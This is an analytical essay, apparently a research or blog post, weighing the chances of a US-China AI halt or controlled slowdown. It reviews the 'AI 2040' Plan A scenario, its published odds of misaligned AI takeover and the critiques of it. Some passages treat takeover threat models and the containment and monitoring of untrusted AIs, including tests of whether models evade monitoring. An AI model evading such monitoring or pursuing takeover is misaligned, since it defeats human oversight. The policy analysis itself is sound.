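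A halt to AI development would also cost companies and investors a fortune, and they would lobby against it. Nuclear arms control faced no such lobbying from would-be buyers, because warheads have no commercial market. Hidden chips also become more useful as algorithms improve, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has hardly changed.

An AI agreement has one large advantage over a missile treaty, which is that countries have less to gain by cheating. A country that secretly builds extra missiles ends up with a larger arsenal, but one that secretly builds a superintelligence it can't control gains nothing or dies with everyone else. This only weakens the incentive to cheat for leaders who believe in the danger. Everyone had seen photographs of Hiroshima before they negotiated about nuclear weapons, and no comparable picture exists for misaligned AI.

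### Covid and sudden changes of policy

In January 2020, hardly anyone in Europe or America expected their government to order them to stay at home. In late March, the US Senate voted 96 to 0 for about two trillion dollars of aid, and by early April about half of humanity was under orders or advice to stay at home. Anyone who had judged the chance of these measures by what politicians were willing to discuss in January would have been badly wrong, and anyone who judges the chance of an AI halt by the politics of 2026 could be too.

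However, each government could impose a Covid lockdown without a rival's agreement, and the lockdown did its own people some good whatever other countries did. International cooperation was much slower. Members of the World Health Organization decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement and adopted it in May 2025, without the United States. So Covid is good evidence that a frightened government might suddenly restrict its own AI companies, but much weaker evidence that two rivals would sign a treaty in time.

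Covid also killed people from the beginning, so voters could see what the restrictions were for. AI might produce a similarly clear warning, or a series of smaller ones that each look manageable. Most governments dropped their Covid restrictions within about two years, while the virus was still spreading. A halt would have to last much longer, with nothing visibly going wrong.

### Talks between the United States and China

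After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Chinese state media reported that the first round took place in September as part of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). At a summit in Washington later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Bessent also said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve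 humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

None of this slows AI down. Even the incident channel is mostly an intention so far. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries will allow.

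Many supporters of the US-China dialogue on AI don't want it to aim at a halt. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the two sides should share technical knowledge about a short list of risks rather than seek a binding treaty or even shared norms. They worry about a repeat of a 2024 meeting in Geneva that drifted into arguments about trade. The United States sent technical experts to that meeting, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible at the moment. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer for its own reasons and learns what the other is doing. He admits that this might not be enough.

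The Shenzhen meeting also suggests that the US may be harder to persuade than China. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). But he could say this without giving anything up, and he has not offered to stop anything. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

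Given this position, it is hard to justify giving a decades-long halt that begins before 2030 more than a few per cent chance, unless the estimate allows for a crisis. The Plan A team's estimate of 5–20% is for a less demanding deal. The dialogue helps a little, because a treaty would need people on both sides who know each other and have already argued about what counts as a serious incident.

### The American response to Claude Mythos, and the polls

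Domestic US policy has moved faster. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown weaknesses in software and would not be released publicly. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. By mid-July, MacCarthy and Schonander report, the government had lifted its controls on Fable 5 but still allowed only approved American users to have the stronger Mythos 5. Trump had also signed an executive order setting up a framework for companies and the government to manage the risks of AI models together.

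An administration that wanted to win the AI race interrupted the sale of a leading American model within three days of its release, which few people would have predicted in 2025. So the legal power exists, and officials are willing to use it. But the order only dealt with who could use the models, and Anthropic remained free to train stronger ones. Officials who want to keep a model from foreigners may be no more likely to agree with China that nobody should build the next one, and may even be less likely.

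American voters seem to favour caution. In a Gallup poll from the spring of 2025, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI down. In a survey that autumn by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, 64% wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until it was proven safe and controllable. But people give up nothing by telling a pollster this, and they might answer differently if the question mentioned falling behind China or a smaller pension. Public support also doesn't always lead to legislation. More than 80% of Americans have supported background checks on all gun buyers for years, and Congress has not required them. The polls show that voters would probably accept a slowdown if a government proposed one, but not that they would punish a government for failing to propose one.

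### The companies' proposals for limits

Some of the pressure for a slowdown now comes from inside the companies it would restrict. In July 2026, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help with a plan to slow AI down (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He and Sam Altman have also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary (The Decoder, *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*).

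On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Their statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits could move as safety methods improve. La Notizia's *Superintelligenza, OpenAI chiede limiti alle capacità dell'IA*, an Italian news report, points out that the proposal includes no new law or government checks and relies on the laboratories to coordinate.

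Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked Congress for binding rules. He wants independent tests, outside evaluators inside the laboratories, and an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to improve the next generation. He also wants stricter controls on exporting chips to China. Together, his proposals might make an American slowdown more likely but a treaty less likely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence, which pushes others to race too.

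OpenAI suggests using perplexity, or loss, as the measure, which is how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Pachocki proposes that each laboratory promise not to go below a certain loss until it can understand and monitor its models to an agreed standard. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve problems.

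Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's own models suggests that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese summary of his reply, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but their scores on a general index of ability rose from 127 to 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored only 137. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including tests of ability after all training is complete and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

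Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models overall. If that also holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure it does, especially once a cap gives companies a reason to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

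Such a cap would be much easier to get than MIRI's treaty but would achieve much less. It would bind only the companies that signed up, and no Chinese laboratory has. Still, one company published data that laboratories rarely share, and a rival did the same within weeks. Governments that wanted to legislate a limit would now have some measurements to start from, and those two leading companies would find it hard to call the idea absurd.

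### The case that a treaty is impossible

Dodge and Hochberg think there is essentially no chance that a treaty would limit advanced AI work in autocratic countries. They argue that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements and then uses its power to avoid the obligations. They expect that American courts and companies would obey an AI treaty, but that the Communist Party would make sure China didn't. They compare China's behavior to that of Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

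The Soviet and Russian record on arms treaties is mixed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which had no inspections, and ran an enormous secret weapons programme in breach of it. New START had inspections, and for its first decade American officials found that Russia was keeping to its limits. The sceptics are right that a treaty can't rely on China's word, but Plan A and MIRI's draft both already assume this and rely on inspectors.

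Dodge and Hochberg cite smuggling as a reason to doubt that inspections would work for chips. Singapore has charged three men over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities have tried to get access to such chips through cloud services. This shows that chips get past export controls when the buyer's government doesn't want to enforce them. A treaty would put inspectors inside the data centres on both sides, but they would also have to find any chips smuggled before it began. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy of denying chips to China as broadly as possible also depends on knowing where the chips go.

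They also argue that China wants arms control because it is behind, and would gain by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. If this is right, it is a reason to expect China to sign. *Introducing Plan A* makes the same point more hopefully, noting that an enforced tie would suit the losing country. But China might accept a tie and reject permanent second place, while the United States might refuse to give up its lead. No deal would then satisfy both unless they feared AI more than they feared each other.

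A leader might also hope to gain personally from winning. Suppose a leader values life under a treaty at 1, losing the race at 0.2 and a catastrophe at 0, and has an even chance of winning if no catastrophe happens. If the race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader will prefer to race only if they value winning at more than about 3.1. If the chance is 80%, they have to value winning at nearly 10. An ambitious leader who thinks the danger is small will race on almost any assumptions. Evidence about the danger can change this calculation even if the leader's character stays the same, but it won't dissuade someone who values supreme power at 100.

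The most common objection to a halt or slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not copy and learn from American ones. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to learn from, so the American lead shrinks by less than people expect. The article concludes that the United States may not need to wait for a treaty before regulating its companies. This answers the objection well for a slowdown of some months, but not for a halt of twenty years, because China would then have plenty of time to catch up by its own efforts.

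### When pessimism makes itself true

The researcher Katja Grace made an early case against giving up on a slowdown in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She observed that people worried about AI had spent some fifteen years on the very ambitious project of designing a perfectly good, godlike machine, yet dismissed persuading people not to build a dangerous one as unrealistic. She listed technologies that people had held back despite their value, such as human cloning, nuclear power and some kinds of medical research. Several of these restraints needed no treaty. She also doubted that AI is an ordinary arms race, since a country gains little by being the first to build something that kills its own people.

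Grace's argument implies that the probability of a plan being carried out depends partly on what people believe that probability is. Suppose governments have a 2% chance of agreeing to a halt if hardly anyone works on it, and a 12% chance if many people do. Either forecast is correct if everybody believes it, because belief in the lower number leads hardly anyone to work on a halt and belief in the higher one leads many people to. A forecaster who reports 2% in the first situation is correct, but anyone who decides not to work on a halt because of that forecast helps keep the chance low. With the multipliers in the invented example, raising the chance of a halt from 2% to 12% raises the overall chance of a good outcome by three percentage points.

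Officials who expect a halt to be rejected can also make an agreement less likely. A diplomat who expects China to refuse won't draft the terms, and if China then receives no proposal, its silence looks like a refusal. Engineers won't build devices for monitoring chips if they expect no one to need them. If a crisis then makes leaders willing to sign an agreement, the terms and the monitoring devices may not be ready.

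But "it would happen if enough people believed in it" is true of nearly any policy, including many that will never happen. Campaigners' pessimism is not why Trump opposed global AI rules. To judge whether Grace's point is more than wishful thinking, we need to know how much a given amount of advocacy has changed policy.

Efforts to halt or slow AI development have had modest results so far. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major laboratory stopped. In 2026, by contrast, the US government restricted access to Claude Mythos within ten weeks of its capabilities becoming public. MacCarthy and Schonander also call Anthropic's announcement of Mythos the turning point for restarting US talks with China. An earlier article of theirs had urged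 the two presidents to restart those talks, but they don't claim that it made the difference.

Suppose the chance of a halt rose from 2% in 2023 to 8% in late 2026, and Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in account for five of those six points. Three years of advocacy then added one point, though a campaigner might take credit for all six. In the invented example, a campaign has to raise the chance of a halt by three points to match research that improves the fallback by one. Nobody knows the real split between advocacy and events, but anyone who claims a campaign had a large effect should at least be able to name a decision that would have gone differently without it.

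Advocacy may also have effects that stay hidden until a crisis. In the calculation at the start of this section, raising the chance of a halt after a crisis from 30% to 35% adds three percentage points to the total, while an equal increase in the chance of a halt without a crisis adds two. *Introducing Plan A* cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes what follows. We can test this after each alarm by checking whether officials use anything that campaigners had prepared. In June 2026, officials used an export control order, a tool they already had.

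## Plans that slow AI down first and then use its help

One plan that campaigners now have ready for the next crisis is a controlled slowdown. Governments would let AI improve until it could help with alignment research, then halt further progress while people and AI did that research. This is less demanding for governments than a halt of several decades, because companies could keep improving and selling their models for some years. It also gives AI-assisted research years, whereas a company in a race might give it only a month. But the plan needs both a durable treaty and honest work from the AIs doing research, so it can fail in the same ways as either a halt or bootstrapping.

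The most detailed example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others published on 9 July 2026. It is a year-by-year story, from 2027 to 2040, in which the United States adopts their recommended plan, Plan A. They don't expect this to happen, but they offer the story's later events as predictions of what would follow if it did. In the announcement, *AI 2040: Plan A*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the plan "the least bad plan we currently know of".

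### How Plan A would work

In the story, AI companies are on course to automate all of their own research in 2030. In 2029 the American president proposes a deal and China accepts. The two governments start by finding the chips. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. In *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), declarations begin with companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100 chips, and within a year they cover anyone who holds more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power. By the end of 2029, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%.

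All new training stops during that year. People can still use existing models while engineers fit data centres with devices that check that nobody is training new models. The hardware is cheap by the industry's standards. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that it would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

Training resumes in 2030 under four principles. The countries *buy time* by slowing down whenever that is necessary to be confident of safety. Under *total research transparency*, companies must publish how they train their models, but customers' conversations stay private. Outsiders can then object to a dangerous method before anyone uses it widely. Publication also lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, which serves the aim of *diffusing AI broadly*.

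The last principle is *reversibility*, which means that if the deal collapses, the world should return roughly to where it was before. The countries therefore get most of their progress from bigger training runs rather than better algorithms, because a published algorithm can't be recalled the way a data centre can be switched off. They also build new data centres where their rival could seize or destroy them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. A country that broke the deal would lose its own chips. The plan's name for this is "mutually assured compute destruction".

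In the scenario that *Introducing Plan A* describes, the United States and China raise a shared limit on how capable AI may be between 2030 and 2035, stopping when AI matches the top human experts in every field. For the next five years, an enormous number of these AIs work on alignment, and the plan relies on containing and monitoring them rather than trusting them. Their first task is to find ways of making AIs trustworthy enough to do the harder research. In the best case, they replace today's neural networks with a more mathematical kind of AI that people can prove things about. The pause can continue indefinitely if five years is too short. In the scenario, five years is enough, and in 2040 governments give aligned AIs the final say over a few matters, such as nuclear weapons, before anyone builds superintelligence.

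Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". He and his colleagues don't want it to take much longer, mainly because the deal might not last, but also because of hidden chips. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that governments would fail to find about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a country using them in secret would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving, until a university's computers were enough to train a dangerous AI and inspectors could not check every computer that powerful.

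That ten-year figure is rough. Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain. If a secret project needed only five years, it could succeed around 2035, when the main alignment effort is just beginning.

Even with the slowdown, the economy in the story doubles roughly every year by the mid-2030s, and only 8% of Americans have paid work, though a "citizens' dividend" makes them rich. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, seriously doubts that a rich country's economy could grow by even 50% in a year. Slower growth wouldn't undermine the case for slowing AI down, but it might leave too little money for the dividend. Either way, the deal would have to survive the American elections of 2032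 and 2036 while most voters were losing their jobs.

### The plans it competes with

Plan A is one of several responses the United States might choose. In Plan B, the government merges the leading American laboratories into one project, sabotages China's AI programme and uses the extra lead to work on safety. In Plan C, the leading laboratory gives up some of its lead without any sabotage, and a variant, C+, adds domestic regulation. In Plan D, which is roughly the default if nobody decides anything, companies race at nearly full speed and devote a small share of their resources, at least 1%, to safety.

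Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. Hamamoto reports Lifland's estimates and the range of odds that five of the authors give for each plan happening.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
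| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: spend some of the lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. Much of the difference comes from the amount of safety research each plan allows. He expects about 200 researcher-years under Plan D and a million under Plan A.

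Estimates of the risk under the less demanding plans vary widely. Larsen and Kokotajlo think Plan C has about a 70% chance of ending in a misaligned takeover, Lifland and Romeo Dean about 50%, and Ryan Greenblatt about 20%. Their estimates for Plan A are much closer together, at 19–30%. These figures rest on somewhat different assumptions, but they suggest that someone with Greenblatt's view of alignment would expect little added safety from replacing Plan C with Plan A. Such a person might still prefer Plan A because it spreads power among more companies and countries.

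Plan S is a shutdown lasting at least a few years, which makes it the closest of the five to a halt-and-theory plan. The authors are sympathetic to it and think it might be better than Plan A. It is simpler, so well-meaning regulators who know little about AI would be less likely to spoil it. They still prefer Plan A because they think even a well-run shutdown could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and the world would then race again with less safety research done.

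### What the published odds cover

The two published probability ranges for adoption describe slightly different events. Rodriguez and Cox report 5–20% for "Plan A (or something like it)", while the 3–15% range is for Plan A itself. The looser definition should have a higher probability, so the ranges may not conflict. The estimates may also have been made at different times. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo had already changed his adoption estimate by early August. He called the July petition by AI companies' employees very encouraging.

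Even if the deal is adopted, it may not last. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the project's own analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. A deal that starts in 2029 or 2030 therefore has about an even chance of reaching 2040 in good condition.

Kokotajlo's roughly 15% chance of "total catastrophe" under Plan A is harder to interpret, because it might already include the futures where the deal breaks down, or it might apply only if the deal holds. He compares the risk to Russian roulette, where one bullet in six chambers gives a 17% chance of death, so his figure may be a loose illustration. The figure is also lower than the 19–30% chance of a misaligned takeover that he and his co-authors give, even though a takeover is only one kind of catastrophe.

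Suppose that 48% of deals break down or degrade and every deal that holds ends well. For the overall chance of catastrophe to be only 15%, at least 69% of the failed deals would also have to end well. That seems high, given that Lifland puts the chance of avoiding takeover in a race at 25%. For his own 72% to include breakdown, at least 42% of failed deals would need to avoid takeover. This is easier to believe, because some of them would only be impaired and others would collapse after years of useful research. So the 15% probably applies to a deal that mostly holds, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

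The ambiguity affects the formula's result for the overall chance of a good outcome. The calculation here uses 10% for adoption, which lies inside both ranges, and 85% for a good outcome under the deal. If the 85% doesn't include breakdown, and a failed deal is assumed to leave the world no better or worse off than the fallback, Plan A's reliability is 52% × 85% plus 48% × the fallback's chance of a good outcome. Weighting Lifland's estimates for B, C+, C and D by the middle of the authors' odds for each puts that chance at about 35%. The other two rows are for a pessimist and for the more hopeful person in the invented example.

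| Fallback (f) | Overall chance (S) if the 85% includes breakdown | Gain from one more point of adoption | Overall chance (S) if it does not | Gain from one more point of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.5% | 0.0075 | 13.9% | 0.0039 |
| 35% | 40.0% | 0.0050 | 37.6% | 0.0026 |
| 60% | 62.5% | 0.0025 | 61.3% | 0.0013 |

The risk that the deal breaks down hardly changes the forecast, because the deal is unlikely to happen anyway, but it nearly halves the value of campaigning for the deal. A campaigner who quotes the 15% without checking what it covers could be wrong about the value of their work by a factor of two.

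The assumption that a failed deal does no harm may be too optimistic. Under Plan A the world keeps building data centres, so if the deal collapsed, it could leave a large compute overhang. Tom Davidson, a critic whom Larsen cites, calls this "dry tinder". Larsen's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power for AI research would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about six times slower. If the reverse also held, ten times as much computing power could shorten a year-long race to about two months.

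How much this matters also depends on how likely the fallback is to go well. Someone who puts that chance at 35% should want the deal even if every failed deal ended in catastrophe, because a 52% chance that the deal holds times an 85% chance that things then go well is 44%. Someone who puts it at 60% should oppose the deal if failed deals would go well less than about a third of the time. For that person, the data centres in Canada and Mongolia are one of the most important parts of the plan. Larsen also suggests a version that slows AI mainly by limiting computing power, which would leave less of it available for a rapid advance if the deal failed and might be easier to enforce.

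So far, success has meant avoiding a takeover or catastrophe. On Lifland's numbers, the chance of avoiding takeover is about 37 percentage points higher under Plan A than under the same mixture of alternatives, but the chance of reaching a great future is only about 25 points higher. People would cause much of what could go wrong under Plan A.

### Whether two rivals would accept the bargain

Friedman objects that Plan A assumes the political change it most needs. The United States and China may both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the ceiling and who inspects military sites. Plan A attracts China by giving its companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. But a deal that protected the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Monitoring can detect violations without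 giving a country any reason to stay in a deal it dislikes.

Friedman also thinks the plan depends on each country having the other's strengths. The American government would have to direct private companies and rebuild their data centres as quickly as China's government can, though Congress, the courts and the states could all get in the way. China would have to become as open to outside auditors as an American company. He says the project acknowledges in its own assessment that many of the verification devices don't exist yet and that core work on some hasn't started, but in its story they are working worldwide within about three years.

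These are strong reasons to keep the estimate of adoption low, and it is already only 5%. They are weaker reasons to dismiss the plan, because it can still be worth trying to raise that chance. Friedman's criticism counts more against the estimate of reliability. A country that signed reluctantly would be quicker to leave when its leaders changed or its rival gained ground, so the chance of breakdown might be well above 48%. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side can take back, and treat Plan A as a distant possibility.

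Kokotajlo expects something more like the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union than a treaty. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, he describes hundreds of officials on both sides in constant contact, planning together without trusting each other. The alliance shows that enemies can cooperate closely when they face the same danger. But it ended within a few years after the danger passed, and Plan A must last for a decade in which the danger may seem to be under control.

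*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a related objection about how the partners would settle disputes. In the story, a Chinese company finds a promising way in 2031 to build models that keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the president phones Xi Jinping and they threaten each other until Xi agrees. Agreements between states normally replace this kind of bargaining with a procedure, and the essay argues that neither country is likely to expose its economy to destruction without one. Destroying data centres would also lack the clear trigger of nuclear deterrence, where radar can detect missiles, because the decision would depend on the opinion of experts who often disagree.

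One of the scenario's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to propose, and that transparency with improvised bargaining is still much better than a secret race. That may be true, but it only addresses how good the deal would be, and the essay's complaint is also about whether anyone would sign it. Friedman adds that vulnerable data centres could tempt a government to strike first, or to destroy them during a false alarm.

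The essay also argues that China probably won't feel it needs such an invasive deal. China leads in robots, batteries and electricity generation, and its leaders may not believe that being some months behind in AI could be fatal. A reply to the essay agrees that this would weaken China's motive, but points out that the United States would have more reason to sign if China caught up. Both countries would still have to want the deal at the same time.

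Governments might also choose the simpler remedy of taking over the AI companies. A reader of the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues asks why a president who believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands at all. A takeover would make a slowdown easier to enforce, but it would also put the most powerful AI under one person's control. Kokotajlo and colleagues fear that outcome more than any other except losing control of AI altogether.

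### Selective optimism

The AI Futures Project paid Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, to criticise the scenario as a part-time consultant for about a year. He thinks it is optimistic about some things and pessimistic about others without making clear which of its choices are recommendations. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039 and governments hand over power in 2040. Readers can't tell whether the project wants such a quick handover or merely thinks that nothing slower is possible. Ngo would prefer a far slower one that gives ordinary people time to understand and accept it. He advised the project to remove every date after the deal begins.

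Ngo also thinks the authors take a race between the United States and China too much for granted. He expects AI to cause serious political trouble inside both countries well before superintelligence. Each American party would fear what the other could do with it, and the Chinese leadership would fear losing control of the population. Both governments might then become cautious for their own reasons. By treating distrust as natural, safety advocates may make racing look normal and restraint look naive. If he is right, some slowdown is more likely than the authors think, but it would begin with domestic law.

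The team has since moved in this direction. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he partly regretted a story in which nothing important happens until the deal with China, because domestic rules would be easier to pass and make a deal more likely. Hamamoto lists the options the team put forward in August. The government could pause improvements in frontier AI, set minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, allow only older models to automate AI research, or let outside assessors enforce a limit on risk. In September, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that leading laboratories spend about half of their computing power on AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to about 10%.

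Starting with domestic rules makes the first step much more likely, since it doesn't depend on China. But the 72% is for all of Plan A, including the deal with China. If the United States passed modest rules and the deal never followed, the result might look more like C+, which Lifland estimates at 45%.

Ngo's other main doubt is about speed. Models have done far better on tests than most people expected ten years ago, but they have changed the world much less than those people would have predicted from the scores. So he expects the AI industry to gain power gradually, over 10 to 20 years. Kokotajlo answered that he has a good record of forecasting AI's effects, and that AI speeding up AI research is a real effect, probably the most important one. The theorems that AI has proved in 2026 also count against Ngo, who had listed far-reaching scientific breakthroughs among the effects still missing.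 If Ngo is still right about speed, people will have more time to correct mistakes without a deal, so the fallback is better and Plan A adds less to it.

Other critics think Plan A doesn't go far enough. One commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that any plan that uses powerful AI and protects the public from its owners could be carried out without the protection, and that the governments and companies in charge will always prefer that version. On this view, only a shutdown (Plan S) avoids the problem, because no one then has the AI. The author who replied to the essay conceded that Plan S is the only alternative with a serious claim to be less frightening than Plan A on surveillance. A shutdown would still need powerful inspectors, as critics of MIRI's treaty point out, but it wouldn't give them large numbers of expert AIs.

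Another reader suggested making a shutdown last by dismantling the factories and machines that produce advanced chips. A member of the team thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that hidden chips would matter more. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would be insignificant next to Plan A's enormous public data centres, but it could be decisive if everyone else had given up their chips.

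### Whether a halt is much harder to get

In 2025, Raymond Arnold, who later spent months helping to produce AI 2040, questioned the political case for a controlled slowdown. People had told him that governments would never agree to a halt, and some then recommended a controlled slowdown instead. Under both plans, the major powers first have to take the enormous step of bringing their AI chips together in places they can all monitor. Arnold doesn't see how governments would do this unless they were far more worried about AI than they are now. Once they were that worried, other expensive measures, including a halt, would be easier to get too.

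The least likely step in both plans is the same: governments bringing chips under joint monitoring. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they do. Suppose they would then have a 70% chance of agreeing to a controlled slowdown if campaigners had asked for one, and a 50% chance of agreeing to a halt if campaigners had asked for that. The overall chances are 7% for the slowdown and 5% for the halt. Someone who judged the halt by today's politics and the slowdown by the politics of a frightened world might have said 1% for the halt and 7% for the slowdown.

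Arnold also thinks people compare a halt with an unrealistically well-run slowdown. Regulators in a slowdown have to tell safer training runs from more dangerous ones, year after year, while companies try to influence them. A halt has borderline cases too, such as which research to ban, but "no large training runs" is a much simpler rule to agree on and enforce. If regulators ran only half of all slowdowns well, the 7% would fall to 3.5%, below the figure for a halt, though the poorly run half might still provide some extra time.

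A halt would also relieve researchers of commercial pressure. When a competitor is about to release a model and the evidence of danger is unclear, a company has a strong incentive to decide that its current safety methods are good enough. Arnold thinks a controlled slowdown could also remove this pressure, but only if a trusted outside body decided when the next training run could start.

One commenter replied that governments would not stop their own projects even if they banned private ones. Political leaders tend to be over 50, and an aligned superintelligence might cure ageing. The commenter argued that a leader who heard from respected experts that the risk was around 20% might well accept it for a chance of not dying. Unlike a halt, a controlled slowdown offers such a leader a way to reach aligned superintelligence. Others answered that most people are horrified by even a 5% risk of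 destroying the world, and that people can want their children to survive without caring about the distant future. Arnold thought that hardly anyone in government was making this calculation. His critic agreed, but expected them to make it once they took superintelligence seriously, which is when they would be considering a halt.

Another reply was that a halt might reduce the risk less than a controlled slowdown would. A successful controlled slowdown lengthens the whole period in which AI becomes dangerous. A halt might begin before AI can do much alignment research, accidentally ban some safety research, and end after an election or a change in the balance of power. The world would then pass through the dangerous period about as quickly as it would have without the halt. This commenter thought a successful controlled slowdown was more likely than a halt long enough for theorists to solve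 alignment in advance, but saw sense in a short halt to prepare for a controlled slowdown.

### Where the two sides differ

Arnold later listed the points that seemed to divide the two camps, and Larsen answered each one. They agreed on more than the names of their plans suggest.

Larsen prefers Plan A mainly because so much can change in 30 years. He and his colleagues have played out this kind of agreement in war games, and it often broke down. War games are limited evidence, since the players can leave a treaty without suffering the consequences. But the result fits the estimate of 48%, and it counts against Plan A almost as much as against a halt, though Plan A aims to finish within about a decade.

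Larsen thinks it is plausible, though he is not confident, that people can get useful alignment research out of AIs that are much stronger than today's but not yet superhuman. If this fails, he would continue the pause and turn to improving human intelligence, as MIRI suggests. Sceptics of a controlled slowdown think that an AI able to do the hard parts of the research would already be too dangerous to rely on. The two sides differ because they disagree about how bad current alignment methods are. Larsen expects the chance of success to rise substantially if developers have years or decades to spare, and thinks that only very strong pessimism would justify giving up Plan A's benefits.

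Two other points mattered less than Arnold had expected. The first was some people's opposition to any deal that might let China build superintelligence first. Larsen would regret that outcome, but would make concessions to China if they made alignment more likely to succeed. The second was the view that a misaligned AI might let humanity keep the Earth or the solar system, since it would give up so little by doing so. Larsen would still count that as a catastrophe, and Greenblatt, who takes the possibility more seriously, said it did not affect his choice of plan.

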